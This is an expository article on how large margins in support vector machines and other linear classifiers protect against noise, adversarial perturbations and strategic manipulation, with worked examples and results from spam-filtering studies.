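# Large margins as a defence against adversarial and strategic manipulation of classifiers

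## Margins and the three sources of altered inputs

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as "spam" or "legitimate" to an email, or "approve" or "deny" to a loan application. The rule takes the input as a list of numbers, called features, and divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each label. The margin of a classifier is the distance from the inputs it classifies correctly to the border between those regions. Researchers in adversarial learning, the study of classifiers under attack, have several times proposed large margins as a defence, as Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022) note in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*. The reasoning is that an attacker must then move an input further to change its label. But not everyone who alters an input is trying to make the classifier wrong. A loan applicant who inflates her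 stated income wants the loan and does not care whether the bank is right about her, and this difference in aims affects how useful a large margin is.

### The score and the distance to the boundary

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. With the features in a vector x, the weights in a vector w and the constant b, the score is w·x + b. The label is +1 if the score is zero or more and −1 if it is negative. Counting zero as positive matters because some of the people being classified have reason to alter their features only until their score reaches exactly zero. *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same convention. The inputs with score zero form the decision boundary, which is a single point when there is one feature, a line when there are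 two, and a hyperplane in general.

The score is not itself a distance. Doubling w and b doubles every score and leaves the boundary where it was. To get a distance, suppose that an input has score s and that someone moves it by a vector δ. The score changes by w·δ. How much change one unit of movement can produce depends on how one measures movement, that is, on the choice of norm. For a given norm, the largest value of w·δ over all moves of length one is, by definition, the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖∗. A move of length d therefore changes the score by at most d‖w‖∗, and bringing the score to zero takes a move of length at least |s|/‖w‖∗. A move in the most effective direction attains this minimum. So the distance from x to the boundary is

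|w·x + b| / ‖w‖∗.

Mangasarian (1997), in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, gave an explicit formula for projecting a point onto a plane under any norm. The ℓ2 norm, or ordinary straight-line distance, is its own dual, so in that case the formula is the one from school geometry. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove this case in the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014) by dropping a perpendicular to the boundary and checking that no other boundary point is nearer.

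With w = (3, 4) and b = 0, the input (2, 1) has a score of 10, and its straight-line distance to the boundary is 10/5 = 2. The ℓ∞ norm counts only the largest change to any single feature. Its dual is the ℓ1 norm, so the distance is 10/(3 + 4) ≈ 1.43, and lowering both features by that amount brings the score to zero. The ℓ1 norm adds up the changes to all features. Its dual is the ℓ∞ norm, which here is the larger weight, 4, so the distance is 10/4 = 2.5, achieved by lowering only the second feature. The distance therefore depends on the norm, and a margin computed in one norm can be misleading about an opponent whose effort is measured in another.

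The margin γ of a whole data set is the smallest distance from any of its points to the boundary, provided that all the points are on the correct side. It depends on the units of the data. As Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out, multiplying every input by a constant multiplies the margin by the same constant, so a margin is meaningful only relative to the size of the inputs or, when there is an opponent, to how far the opponent can move them.

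### The support vector machine and the original case for margins

When some hyperplane separates the positive training examples from the negative ones, infinitely many usually do. The support vector machine (SVM) picks the one with the largest margin. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number leaves the hyperplane unchanged, so we can scale them to give the closest examples scores of exactly +1 and −1. The margin is then 1/‖w‖, and maximising it means minimising ‖w‖² subject to y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 for every example x with true label y. The examples that meet this condition with equality are the support vectors, and the solution for w is a weighted sum of them alone.

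Many data sets do not separate cleanly. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, introduced a soft margin, which lets some examples violate the condition at a price. In its now standard form the soft-margin SVM minimises λ‖w‖² plus the average hinge loss, where

hinge loss = max{0, 1 − y(w·x + b)}

and λ sets the balance between the two terms. An example on the correct side with a score of size 1 or more costs nothing. One on the correct side with a score of size 0.4 still costs 0.6, although its label is right, and one on the wrong side by the same amount costs 1.4. The charge on examples that are correct but close is what pushes the boundary away from the data.

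Cortes and Vapnik were interested in generalisation, meaning accuracy on new data, rather than defence, although later work found that penalising ‖w‖ is equivalent, in certain settings, to protecting against bounded perturbations. Their method maps inputs into a feature space of very high dimension, up to a billion or more, and separates them there with a hyperplane. In a space that large, many hyperplanes fit the training data, but not all of them do well on new examples. Cortes and Vapnik showed that when the training data can be separated without error, the expected error on a new example is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples, a bound that does not include the dimension of the space.

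They tested the idea on handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, with 7,300 images for training and 2,000 for testing. A linear separator misclassified 12.0% of the test digits, and quadratic features reduced the error to 4.7%. With polynomial features of degree three to seven, the error stayed between 4.2% and 4.4%, while the dimension of the feature space rose from about a million to about 10¹⁶. The error should have risen if the extra dimensions had led to overfitting. The experiment did not include an opponent trying to cause errors.

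The theory has since become sharper. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David consider inputs of length at most ρ that a hyperplane through the origin separates with margin γ. With probability at least 1 − δ (here a small failure probability, no longer a move) over m training examples, the error of the SVM is at most

√(4(ρ/γ)²/m) + √(2 log(2/δ)/m).

If ρ stays the same, doubling the margin cuts the number of examples needed for a given value of the first term to a quarter. Their example is sorting short documents by topic. A dictionary has more than 100,000 words, each a separate dimension, but each document contains few of them, and a few dozen weighted words are enough to recognise a topic. By their rough estimate, the quantity that replaces the dimension in the bound is below 10,000.

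A larger margin on the training data supports a stronger guarantee about a classifier's error on new data. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) builds on a proof that shows why. If most points lie far from the boundary, one can compress the weight vector w into a lower-dimensional space and round it to a coarse grid without changing the labels of many points. The infinite set of hyperplanes then behaves almost like a finite one, and the larger the margin, the smaller that set can be. With fewer candidates, there is less chance that any of them fits the training data by luck. Bounds of this kind go back to Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor in 1999, and Larsen and Schalburg prove the first that is asymptotically tight. For data separable with margin γ, inputs of length at most 1 and n training examples, its main term is of order ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n).

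The guarantee assumes, however, that new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. An opponent who studies the finished classifier and then alters inputs breaks that assumption, so the guarantee no longer holds. Showing that a margin protects against such an opponent requires a separate argument.

### Noise, adversaries and strategic agents

The mildest source of altered inputs is noise. Abu-Mostafa, Magdon-Ismail and Lin (2015), in *Support Vector Machines*, motivate the wide margin by placing an identical disc around each data point, with a radius equal to the possible measurement error. The true point may lie anywhere in the disc. If the margin exceeds the radius, no measurement error can change a label. If the margin is smaller, chance determines whether an error changes a label. The discs would be the same for any classifier, because the noise does not depend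 on where the boundary is.

An adversary, unlike noise, responds to the classifier. It gains from any wrong prediction, so it pushes positives toward the negative side and negatives toward the positive side. Levanon and Rosenfeld write the adversary's payoff as 1 if the prediction differs from the true label and 0 otherwise, minus half the cost of the change. A simpler version, common in work on robustness, lets the adversary move an input freely up to a fixed distance. In both versions, the adversary's reach r is the greatest distance it can or will move an input. If the margin is larger than r, every attack on the data fails, just as noise of radius r would. If the margin is smaller, the adversary does more harm than noise, because every point within r of the boundary is certain to be misclassified, whereas noise moves such points across only by chance.

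The third source is the strategic agent, a person or firm that changes its own features, at a cost, to get the prediction it prefers. The standard model comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015). A player called Jury publishes a classifier f. A second player, Contestant, sees f and may change its original features x. Jury aims to predict the label of the original features. The paper's example is school admission. The number of books in the parents' home correlates strongly with a student's success, so using it helps a classifier predict success until parents who know this buy books that nobody reads. These books do not make the child a better student, so the true label does not change.

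Hardt and colleagues explain why the older zero-sum models, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, fit such cases badly. When a good college admits a good student, both benefit. An adversary would try to get that student rejected, which a strategic agent would never do. The model depends on two assumptions about information. The first is that the agent knows the classifier. Hardt and colleagues defend this by arguing that secrecy is a weak protection, since details leak and outsiders can infer a good deal from published decisions. The second is that the original features are private. Levanon and Rosenfeld observe that altering them would be futile if the bank or school could see the originals.

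### What a strategic agent does

The agent's best response is the change of features that maximises gain minus cost. Let every agent prefer the label +1, and let the labels themselves be the payoffs, so that going from −1 to +1 is a gain of 2. Let moving from x to x′ cost c‖x′ − x‖, a fixed price c per unit of distance. In symbols, the agent chooses x′ to maximise

sign(w·x′ + b) − c‖x′ − x‖, with sign(0) = +1.

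Shen and colleagues work through the cases. An agent whose score is already zero or more has the label it wants, and any move would only cost it something. For an agent with a negative score, a move that stays on the negative side is also pure loss. What remains is a move that reaches the boundary. The cheapest one has length |w·x + b|/‖w‖∗, by the distance formula, and it is worth making if c times that length is no more than 2. The agent's reach is therefore r = 2/c, the gain divided by the price per unit. The agent moves exactly when

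−r‖w‖∗ ≤ w·x + b < 0,

which describes a band just below the boundary. Having got to the boundary it stops there, because the label is now +1 and each further step costs c and adds nothing.

An agent at distance exactly r is indifferent between moving and staying. Shen and colleagues assume that it moves, while Hardt and colleagues assume that it stays. The choice affects only points at that distance, but small worked examples often include them. The response can keep the same form even when the cost per unit of distance is not constant. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) allows the cost to be any smooth, strictly increasing function of the gap between two values on a line, and people below the threshold and within reach still move exactly to it, while everyone else stays put. The reach is then the distance at which the cost equals the gain.

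The assumption that agents calculate correctly is more doubtful. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024) compares rational agents with agents who misjudge how much weight the classifier gives to each feature. Some of the agents who misjudge the weights undershoot the boundary and gain nothing from their effort, while others overshoot it and put in more effort than they needed to. Well-informed, rational agents should stop exactly on the boundary, but a real population would probably scatter around it.

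### Four points on a line

A small data set with a single feature, such as a test score, shows how the three sources differ. Two negatives are at −3 and −1, two positives are at 1 and 3, and the classifier accepts anyone at 0 or above. With w = 1 and b = 0, the score equals the feature and the margin is 1. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) studies a similar setting, with test scores, threshold rules and a cost equal to the distance moved. With that cost and a gain of 2, the agent's reach is 2. For comparison, assume that the adversary also has reach 2 and that noise shifts a point by at most 2 in either direction.

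| Point | True label | Noise of up to 2 | Adversary, reach 2 | Strategic agent, reach 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1 | Shifts it at random; the label cannot change | Cannot get it to 0 | Stays; crossing would cost 3 for a gain of 2 |
| −1 | −1 | Shifts it at random; the label changes if it rises by 1 or more | Moves it to 0 or above | Moves to 0 at a cost of 1 |
| 1 | +1 | Shifts it at random; the label changes if it falls by more than 1 | Moves it below 0 | Stays; already accepted |
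| 3 | +1 | Shifts it at random; the label cannot change | Cannot get it below 0 | Stays; already accepted |

If every shift between −2 and 2 is equally likely, noise makes the classifier mislabel each of the two inner points one time in four, an average of half an error across the four points. The adversary makes it mislabel both inner points every time. The strategic agent causes one error, at −1, which is always a false acceptance.

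An SVM trained on these points would return the same classifier. The points at −1 and 1 are its support vectors, the hinge loss is zero on all four points, and any other threshold would have a smaller margin. The largest available margin is therefore half the margin needed to protect the nearest point from either opponent. However, only the negatives just below the boundary are vulnerable to the strategic agent, and moving the threshold can protect against that.

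## The support vector machine as a defence against bounded perturbations

For a linear classifier, we can calculate exactly how much a margin protects against an adversary that can move inputs only a limited distance.

### The worst-case hinge loss

Suppose that an adversary may replace an input x with x + δ, where δ is any move of length at most r. The classifier is right about x when y(w·x + b) is positive, and by the dual-norm argument in the previous section, the most effective move lowers this quantity by r‖w‖∗. The hinge loss rises as y(w·x + b) falls, so the same move also does the most damage to the loss:

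worst-case hinge loss = max{0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + r‖w‖∗}.

*Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) proves the corresponding formula for any loss that rises as s = y(w·x + b) falls. Much of the work on gradient descent uses one such loss, the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−s)).

The classifier from the previous section, with w = (3, 4) and b = 0, gives a positive example at (2, 1) a score of 10. With r = 2, an ℓ1 adversary, whose absolute changes to the features can sum to at most 2, can lower the score by 8, which leaves the loss at zero. An ℓ2 adversary can lower the score by 10, to the boundary, for a loss of 1. An ℓ∞ adversary, which can change each feature by up to 2, can lower the score by 14 to −4, so the example is misclassified and the loss is 5.

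All examples keep their correct labels under attack if each satisfies y(w·x + b) > r‖w‖∗. By the distance formula, this means that the margin exceeds r. (A positive example at distance exactly r also survives, because a score of zero counts as positive, but a negative one does not.) The classifier with the largest margin therefore tolerates the largest r. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) restates an older result from robust optimisation that, for separable data, finding this classifier is equivalent to minimising ‖w‖∗ subject to y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 for every example. With the ℓ2 norm, this minimisation problem is the SVM, which the defender can solve without knowing r.

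If r is larger than the largest available margin, no linear classifier can protect every example. For the four points from the previous section, at −3, −1, 1 and 3, the largest margin is 1. For any r below 1, setting w = 1/(1 − r) and b = 0 gives zero worst-case hinge loss on all four. At r = 1.5, the lowest possible average worst-case loss is 2/3. The classifier that achieves it protects only the outer points, although a threshold at 1 would protect all but the positive point at 1. At r = 2, no choice of w and b gives an average below 1, which w = 0 and b = 0 already achieve, so training against this adversary may not produce a useful classifier. As Faghri and colleagues note, a classifier trained against large enough perturbations ignores its input and predicts the more common label.

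The term r‖w‖∗ penalises both positives and negatives because the adversary attacks both. Strategic agents move in only one direction, so they require a different loss, the strategic hinge.

### Shared and separate budgets

In the worst-case hinge loss, the norm of w is inside the maximum. In the ordinary soft-margin SVM it is outside, as a separate penalty. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, showed that the outside penalty also corresponds to an opponent, but one with a different kind of limit. This opponent has a single budget c for the whole training set of m examples. It can choose any moves δ₁, …, δₘ as long as

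‖δ₁‖ + … + ‖δₘ‖ ≤ c.

If no hyperplane separates the training data, then for every w and b the largest total hinge loss that the opponent can cause is

c‖w‖∗ + Σ max{0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)}.

Minimising the worst case is therefore the same as minimising the ordinary hinge loss plus a penalty on the norm. The standard SVM squares the norm, but Xu and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to changing the trade-off constant.

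Moving example i by a distance cᵢ raises its hinge loss by at most cᵢ‖w‖∗, so perturbations totalling c can add at most c‖w‖∗ to the total loss. Xu and colleagues show that the opponent can reach this bound by assuming that the data are not separable. Some example is then on the wrong side for any w and b. Its hinge loss is already positive, so the opponent can add the full c‖w‖∗ by applying the entire perturbation to that example.

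The full theorem also covers limits on the opponent other than this budget. The allowed changes to a single example can form any bounded, symmetric set around zero, such as an ellipsoid. The opponent must be able to use its whole allowance on any one example, and if it divides the allowance among several, the shares must add up to no more than the whole. The penalty is therefore the same whether the opponent can alter just one training example by up to c or divide c among all of them.

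On separable data the formula gives only an upper bound. For the same four points, with w = 2, b = 0 and c = 1, it gives a worst case of 2, but the true figure is 1, because the opponent uses up half its budget on an inner point before the hinge loss starts to rise. The theorem therefore establishes less for SVMs that map inputs into a space of very high dimension, where some popular mappings always make the data separable. That version of the theorem also disturbs the mapped points rather than the original inputs. Xu and colleagues connect the two by showing that, under mild conditions, moving an input slightly moves its image only slightly.

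Now give each example its own budget r. The opponent no longer has to choose where to spend, and the total worst-case loss is

Σ max{0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + r‖w‖∗}.

With separate budgets, an example far enough on the correct side contributes nothing, not even a share of the norm term. Under a shared budget on inseparable data, the full penalty c‖w‖∗ always applies. To cover every disturbance that a shared budget of c allows, each of the m examples would need its own budget of c, so the total disturbance could reach mc. Xu and colleagues consider this too conservative, and they cite earlier experiments in which ordinary regularised classifiers often did better than classifiers with separate budgets when the disturbance resembled noise.

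That argument is good when the disturbance is noise but weaker when there is an attacker. If a thousand people send spam, one sender's alterations do not use up another's budget. The equivalence seems to me to show that regularised SVMs have protection against a limited total disturbance, which averages only c/m per example, although it is sometimes taken to mean that they are robust to attack in general.

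The version with separate budgets more closely matches an attack on every input. *Gap Safe Screening Rules for Fast Training of Robust Support Vector Machines* (2026) uses this version and gives each training example its own bound.

The position of the norm also affects training in practice. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) compares the two approaches in neural networks that classify handwritten digits. Training on perturbed images worked well with a limit of 0.25 on the change to each pixel. An ℓ1 penalty on the first layer's weights was too strong even with a coefficient of 0.0025, and the network got stuck at an error of more than 5% on its training data. The paper attributes this to the penalty not switching off once the margin is good. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) describes the same difference for linear models, where perturbing the examples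 shifts the data relative to the loss, while penalising the weights rescales the loss.

Xu and colleagues also use their result to explain why SVMs do well on new data when nobody is attacking. They treat the test set as a disturbed copy of the training set and pair each test example with a nearby training example that has the same label. As the samples grow, the share of examples they can pair approaches one, so a classifier protected against small disturbances is also protected against ordinary sampling variation.

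### How the norm changes the margin

With many features, the choice of norm can change the margin a great deal. Suppose that there are 100 features and that a classifier gives each of them a weight of 0.1. A second classifier gives one feature a weight of 1 and ignores the rest. Both give a certain input a score of 1. The distance from that input to the boundary is 1 divided by the dual norm of the weights:

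| Limit on the opponent | 100 weights of 0.1 | One weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all changes (ℓ1) | 10 | 1 |
| Straight-line distance (ℓ2) | 1 | 1 |
| Largest change to any feature (ℓ∞) | 0.1 | 1 |

Maximising the ℓ2 margin does not favour either classifier on this input. But an opponent who can lower every feature by slightly more than 0.1 defeats the equal-weight classifier, because a hundred small changes add up, while the single-feature classifier easily withstands the same attack. The equal-weight classifier is much safer against an opponent who can make only a few large changes. With d features, the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary can be smaller than the ℓ2 distance by a factor of up to √d.

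Images have many features, and an attack that changes every pixel slightly can be very effective against a linear model. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%. An attack that changed each pixel by up to 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%.

The remedy for a linear classifier is to penalise the norm dual to the one that bounds the perturbation. For ℓ∞ attacks this is the ℓ1 norm of w, and penalising it favours classifiers with a few large weights. But if no small group of features separates the classes well, the best ℓ∞ margin may be small whatever the penalty. In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) study which penalty suits which set of perturbations. They also find that the training algorithm can significantly affect robustness,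 even when the training loss already includes the attack.

### The margin that gradient descent finds

Many linear classifiers are trained without a penalty on the weights, usually by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. On separable data the logistic loss has no minimum, because scaling up a separating w always lowers it. The weights therefore grow without limit, but the predicted labels depend only on their direction.

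Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction converges to that of the ℓ2 maximum-margin classifier. After t steps,

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the SVM solution and the remainder ρ(t) grows much more slowly than log t. The reason is the exponential tail of the loss. An example with y(w·x) = 5 pulls on the weights about 150 times as hard as one with y(w·x) = 10. As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary come to dominate the gradient. The direction of w is then a weighted sum of those examples alone, as in an SVM. Gradient descent has a related tendency in neural networks, although what it enlarges there is not a distance in input space.

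The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of training steps, but the gap between the current margin and the largest one can shrink as slowly as 1/log t. At that rate, halving the gap that remains after a thousand steps means training for a million steps in total. Charles and colleagues illustrate this with a single training example, a positive at (1, 0), and weights that start at (0, c). The second weight never changes, because the second feature is zero, and the first grows roughly as log t. With c = 5 and a step size of 1, reaching a margin of 0.9 out of a possible 1 takes about 30,000 steps, and reaching 0.99 takes more than 10¹⁵. A defender who stops training when the loss looks small may therefore have a much smaller margin than the theorem guarantees in the limit.

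The result also applies to classifiers without a constant term b. One can add b by giving every input an extra feature equal to 1, but gradient descent then minimises ‖w‖² + b² instead of ‖w‖², which Soudry and colleagues note does not give the SVM solution.

A different optimiser leads to a different margin. Faghri and colleagues consider steepest descent, a family of methods that take the most effective step of a given length, measured in a chosen norm. Ordinary gradient descent uses the ℓ2 norm and gives the greatest resistance to ℓ2 perturbations. Coordinate descent changes one weight at a time, which keeps the sum of the weights' absolute values small and gives the greatest resistance to ℓ∞ perturbations. Sign gradient descent changes every weight by the same magnitude, which keeps the largest weight small and gives the greatest resistance to ℓ1 perturbations. In their tests on synthetic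 separable data with more features than examples, the classifier trained with the matching optimiser tolerated the largest perturbation in each case. The differences grew with the ratio of features to examples.

The margin that Adam, a widely used optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, maximises depends on its settings. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) reports that Adam converges to what it calls the ℓ∞ maximum margin when every step uses the full data set. This norm is applied to w, so by duality the protection is against ℓ1 changes to the input. With one example per step, Adam can instead converge to the ℓ2 maximum margin on some data. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) reports that Adam also reaches the ℓ2 margin when the small constant added to avoid dividing by zero is kept fixed, and the ℓ∞ margin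 when it is removed. Someone who relies on the optimiser for protection would need to check these details, whereas an explicit penalty includes the norm in its formula.

### What adversarial training converges to

Adversarial training trains the classifier directly on the worst-case loss. At each step, it moves every training example as far as the assumed limit allows in the direction that raises the loss most, then takes a gradient step on the moved examples. For a linear classifier, the worst move has an exact formula, so this takes little more computation than ordinary training.

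Charles and colleagues show that the main gain is speed. Let γ be the largest ℓ2 margin and α < γ the size of the training perturbation. Gradient descent on the perturbed examples reaches a margin of α in a number of steps that is polynomial in 1/(γ − α), where plain gradient descent may need exponentially many. The argument is simplest for a variant of the perceptron, an early algorithm that updates the weights only when it finds an example it gets wrong. The variant also updates when an example is within α of the boundary. If all inputs have length at most 1, each update moves w at least γ − α further along the direction of the maximum-margin classifier, while the length of w after T updates is at most √T(1 + α). The updates must therefore stop after at most

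((1 + α)/(γ − α))²

of them. With γ = 0.1, the algorithm reaches a margin of 0.05 within 441 updates, but the bound for a margin of 0.09 is 11,881.

This result depends on the gradient steps. Charles and colleagues also consider a learner that adds the perturbed examples to its data each round and then picks any hyperplane that separates all the data collected so far. In the worst case, this learner keeps choosing hyperplanes with small margins for a number of rounds exponential in the number of features.

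Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) show in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* that, when the perturbations are ℓ2 and smaller than γ, adversarial training converges to the same ℓ2 maximum-margin classifier as plain gradient descent. It can converge much faster, with an error of about 1/√T after T steps, but only if the perturbation size is set very close to γ, which a defender would not normally know in advance. In the experiments by Charles and colleagues, the margin rose quickly to the size of the training perturbation and improved slowly after that.

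For perturbations bounded in other norms, training converges to a compromise between the ℓ2 margin and the margin in the attack's norm. Li and colleagues show that training against ℓ∞ perturbations of size r leads to the classifier with the largest ℓ2 margin after the worst ℓ∞ attack of that size. In the earlier choice between 100 equal weights and a single weight, the equal-weight classifier might have an ℓ2 margin of 3 and an ℓ∞ margin of 0.3, while the single-feature classifier has a margin of 1 in both norms. After an ℓ∞ attack of size r, the remaining ℓ2 margins are 3 − 10r and 1 − r. If these were the only candidates, training with r = 0.1 would select the equal weights, with a remaining margin of 2 against 0.9, although an attack of size 0.35 defeats them and not the single-feature classifier. Training would select the single-feature classifier only if r were above about 0.22.

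Adversarial training therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ margin of at least the r used in training, but it finds the largest ℓ∞ margin only as r approaches that maximum. The guarantee is also asymptotic. The convergence rate Li and colleagues prove for norms other than ℓ2 is again logarithmic, and *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) points out that their proof requires exponentially small steps.

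## Spam filters trained against an active opponent

The adversary behind the worst-case hinge loss attacks positives and negatives alike, but a spammer has no control over the legitimate email other people send. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game in which the spammer alters only spam, and only when the gain from getting a message past the filter exceeds the cost of altering it. In one experiment the gain was 20 and each added word cost 1, so the spammer could add up to 20 words. The filter was naive Bayes, which scores a message by adding up a weight for each word. On a corpus of 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list, it missed 94 spam messages when they were unaltered and all 481 after the spammer added words. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that estimates how likely each incoming message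 is to be altered spam, and it missed only 93. This result depends on each side knowing the other's payoffs and on the spammer not expecting the filter to change. When both sides kept adapting in turn, the filter's performance alternated between two levels because the spammer repeatedly dropped the same innocuous words and then returned to them.

### A support vector machine that expects spam to move

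*Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues, 2012) applies the same restriction to the SVM. The paper labels spam +1 and legitimate email −1, so here the sender wants the negative label. The classifier minimises worst-case hinge loss on spam and ordinary hinge loss on legitimate email. The paper considers two limits on how far spam can move.

In the free-range attack, the sender can move each feature part of the way to either end of its range. If feature j has the value xⱼ and can lie anywhere between lⱼ and uⱼ, the change δⱼ must satisfy

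f(lⱼ − xⱼ) ≤ δⱼ ≤ f(uⱼ − xⱼ),

where f runs from 0 (no attack) to 1 (any value in the range). The sender needs to know only the ranges of the features.

In the restrained attack, the sender moves a message towards a target t, such as the average legitimate email, and can go less far when the target is more distant. The reasoning is that spam that looks too much like ordinary email no longer sells anything. As a share of the distance to the target, the limit is

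0 ≤ δⱼ/(tⱼ − xⱼ) ≤ s(1 − q|tⱼ − xⱼ|/(|xⱼ| + |tⱼ|)).

The constants s and q lie between 0 and 1, and a larger s or a smaller q means a stronger attack. With s = 1 and q = 1, a feature with value 1 and target 3 can move halfway, to 2. With s = 1 and q = 0.5, it can move three quarters of the way, to 2.5. At q = 1, a feature with value 0 cannot move at all, so if the features are word counts, the sender cannot add a word the message lacks. Adding words was the attack that defeated naive Bayes.

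The worst free-range attack lowers every feature that has a positive weight and raises every feature that has a negative one, as far as the limits allow. It reduces the score of a spam message by

f Σⱼ [max(wⱼ, 0)(xⱼ − lⱼ) + max(−wⱼ, 0)(uⱼ − xⱼ)].

This expression replaces r‖w‖∗ in the worst-case hinge loss and applies only to spam. It is convex in w, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Zhou and colleagues replace the sender's maximisation with its dual, an equivalent minimisation that they merge with the training problem to get a convex program for each attack. *Convex Adversarial Collective Classification* (Torkamani, 2013) uses the same substitution for linked objects such as web pages, where a page's label depends on its neighbours' labels.

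Suppose the four points from the first section are legitimate emails at −3 and −1 and spam at 1 and 3, with the feature ranging from −3 to 3. With f = 0.25, the spam at 1 can move as low as 0 and the spam at 3 as low as 1.5. Training then gives w = 2 and b = 1, which puts the boundary at −0.5 instead of 0. The original spam at 1 is now 1.5 from the boundary, while the legitimate email at −1 is only 0.5 from it. The defender can use almost the whole gap of 2 against spam because only spam moves, whereas an adversary that attacked both classes would force the defender to split the gap evenly.

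### When the assumed attack is too weak or too strong

Zhou and colleagues tested their classifiers by moving each spam message in the test set part of the way towards a randomly chosen legitimate one. They deliberately chose an attack that matched neither of the attack models used in training. The simulated sender ignores the filter, so these tests do not show how the classifiers would perform against someone who had studied them.

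One data set, Spambase, has 4,601 emails, 39.4% of them spam, with 57 features each. The classifiers learned from about 230 emails at a time, and the accuracies below are averages over ten runs. The last three columns are for the restrained model with s = 1.

| Share of the distance moved | Ordinary SVM | Weak attack assumed (q = 0.9) | Moderate attack assumed (q = 0.5) | Strong attack assumed (q = 0.1) |
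|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 83.6% |
| 30% | 81.2% | 82.1% | 86.0% | 84.0% |
| 50% | 76.1% | 76.6% | 84.9% | 83.9% |
| 70% | 68.6% | 72.0% | 80.4% | 81.5% |
| 100% | 59.1% | 57.9% | 58.6% | 59.7% |

Training for a moderate attack lowered accuracy by one percentage point when there was no attack and raised it by almost nine when spam moved halfway towards legitimate mail. Training for a weak attack gave little protection against a stronger one, and training for a strong attack lowered accuracy by nearly five points when there was none. In the last row, every spam message has become a copy of a legitimate one, so no filter can tell them apart. Labelling everything legitimate would score slightly higher there, at about 60.6%.

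The free-range model was more likely to be too pessimistic. On a collection of 350,000 web pages, the ordinary SVM was 87.4% accurate without an attack, but the free-range classifier with f = 0.5 reached only 68.4%. With f at 0.7 or 0.9, its accuracy was 60.6% whatever the attack, as would be expected if it gave every page the same label. The restrained classifier with s = 0.5 and q = 1 did much better. When spam moved halfway, it was 77.2% accurate, against 65.9% for the SVM. In Zhou and colleagues' results without an attack, the restrained model was 85.5% accurate at this setting, against 87.1% for the SVM, and 82.2% accurate at s = 0.9, although they write that it loses nothing on this collection.

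How much the method can help also depends on how far apart the classes are. On artificial data with a clear gap, the free-range classifier with f = 0.5 was 99.6% accurate when spam moved halfway, compared with 75.1% for the SVM. On artificial data with many points near the boundary, the same classifier was 65.4% accurate before any attack, compared with 93.2% for the SVM. The restrained classifier never beat the SVM by as much as one percentage point on this data. Without a gap, moving the boundary away from the spam misclassifies legitimate email.

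Zhou and colleagues advise starting from an attack strength that experts consider plausible and raising it until accuracy begins to fall. For the restrained model, they found that q of at most 0.5, or s of at least 0.5, worked well against a wide range of attacks. For the free-range model, they recommend f of at most 0.3. One can also set these constants separately for each feature, since a sender may be able to change only some features.

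Recent filters based on language models can be fairly resistant without being trained against an opponent. *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025) reports that Mistral 7B, a small open model not trained on the task, was 94.9% to 97% accurate on altered spam text messages and 94.9% accurate on the originals.

### Senders with interests of their own

In the training problem of Zhou and colleagues, the sender tries to make the filter's loss on spam as large as possible. Because only spam is altered, the sender wants it to get the lowest possible score. A self-interested spammer would want the same if alterations carried no penalty up to the limit. Maximising the filter's loss and serving the sender's own interest become different aims when legitimate senders also respond to the filter.

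*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) treats all senders, legitimate and abusive, as a single player. The game is a Stackelberg game because the email provider commits to a filter, which the sender sees before altering any email. Brückner and Scheffer argue that the worst-case assumption is often too pessimistic, because the sender's goals conflict with the provider's but are not their exact opposite. For example, a fraudster wants to profit from stolen account details, while the provider wants to catch spam and block almost no legitimate email.

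With equal weight on every email, the sender's cost for altering x to x′ is

ℓ(w·x′) + (c/2)‖x′ − x‖²,

where ℓ is the sender's loss from the resulting score and c sets the price of alterations. Setting the derivative to zero gives the response

x′ = x − (ℓ′(w·x′)/c)w.

The sender therefore moves each email along the direction of w, and moves it further when there is more to gain from a lower score. The provider chooses w to minimise its own loss on the altered emails. This nests the sender's optimisation inside the provider's, and such problems are hard in general. For smooth, convex ℓ, Brückner and Scheffer replace the sender's problem with the equation above, so that standard solvers can find a local optimum.

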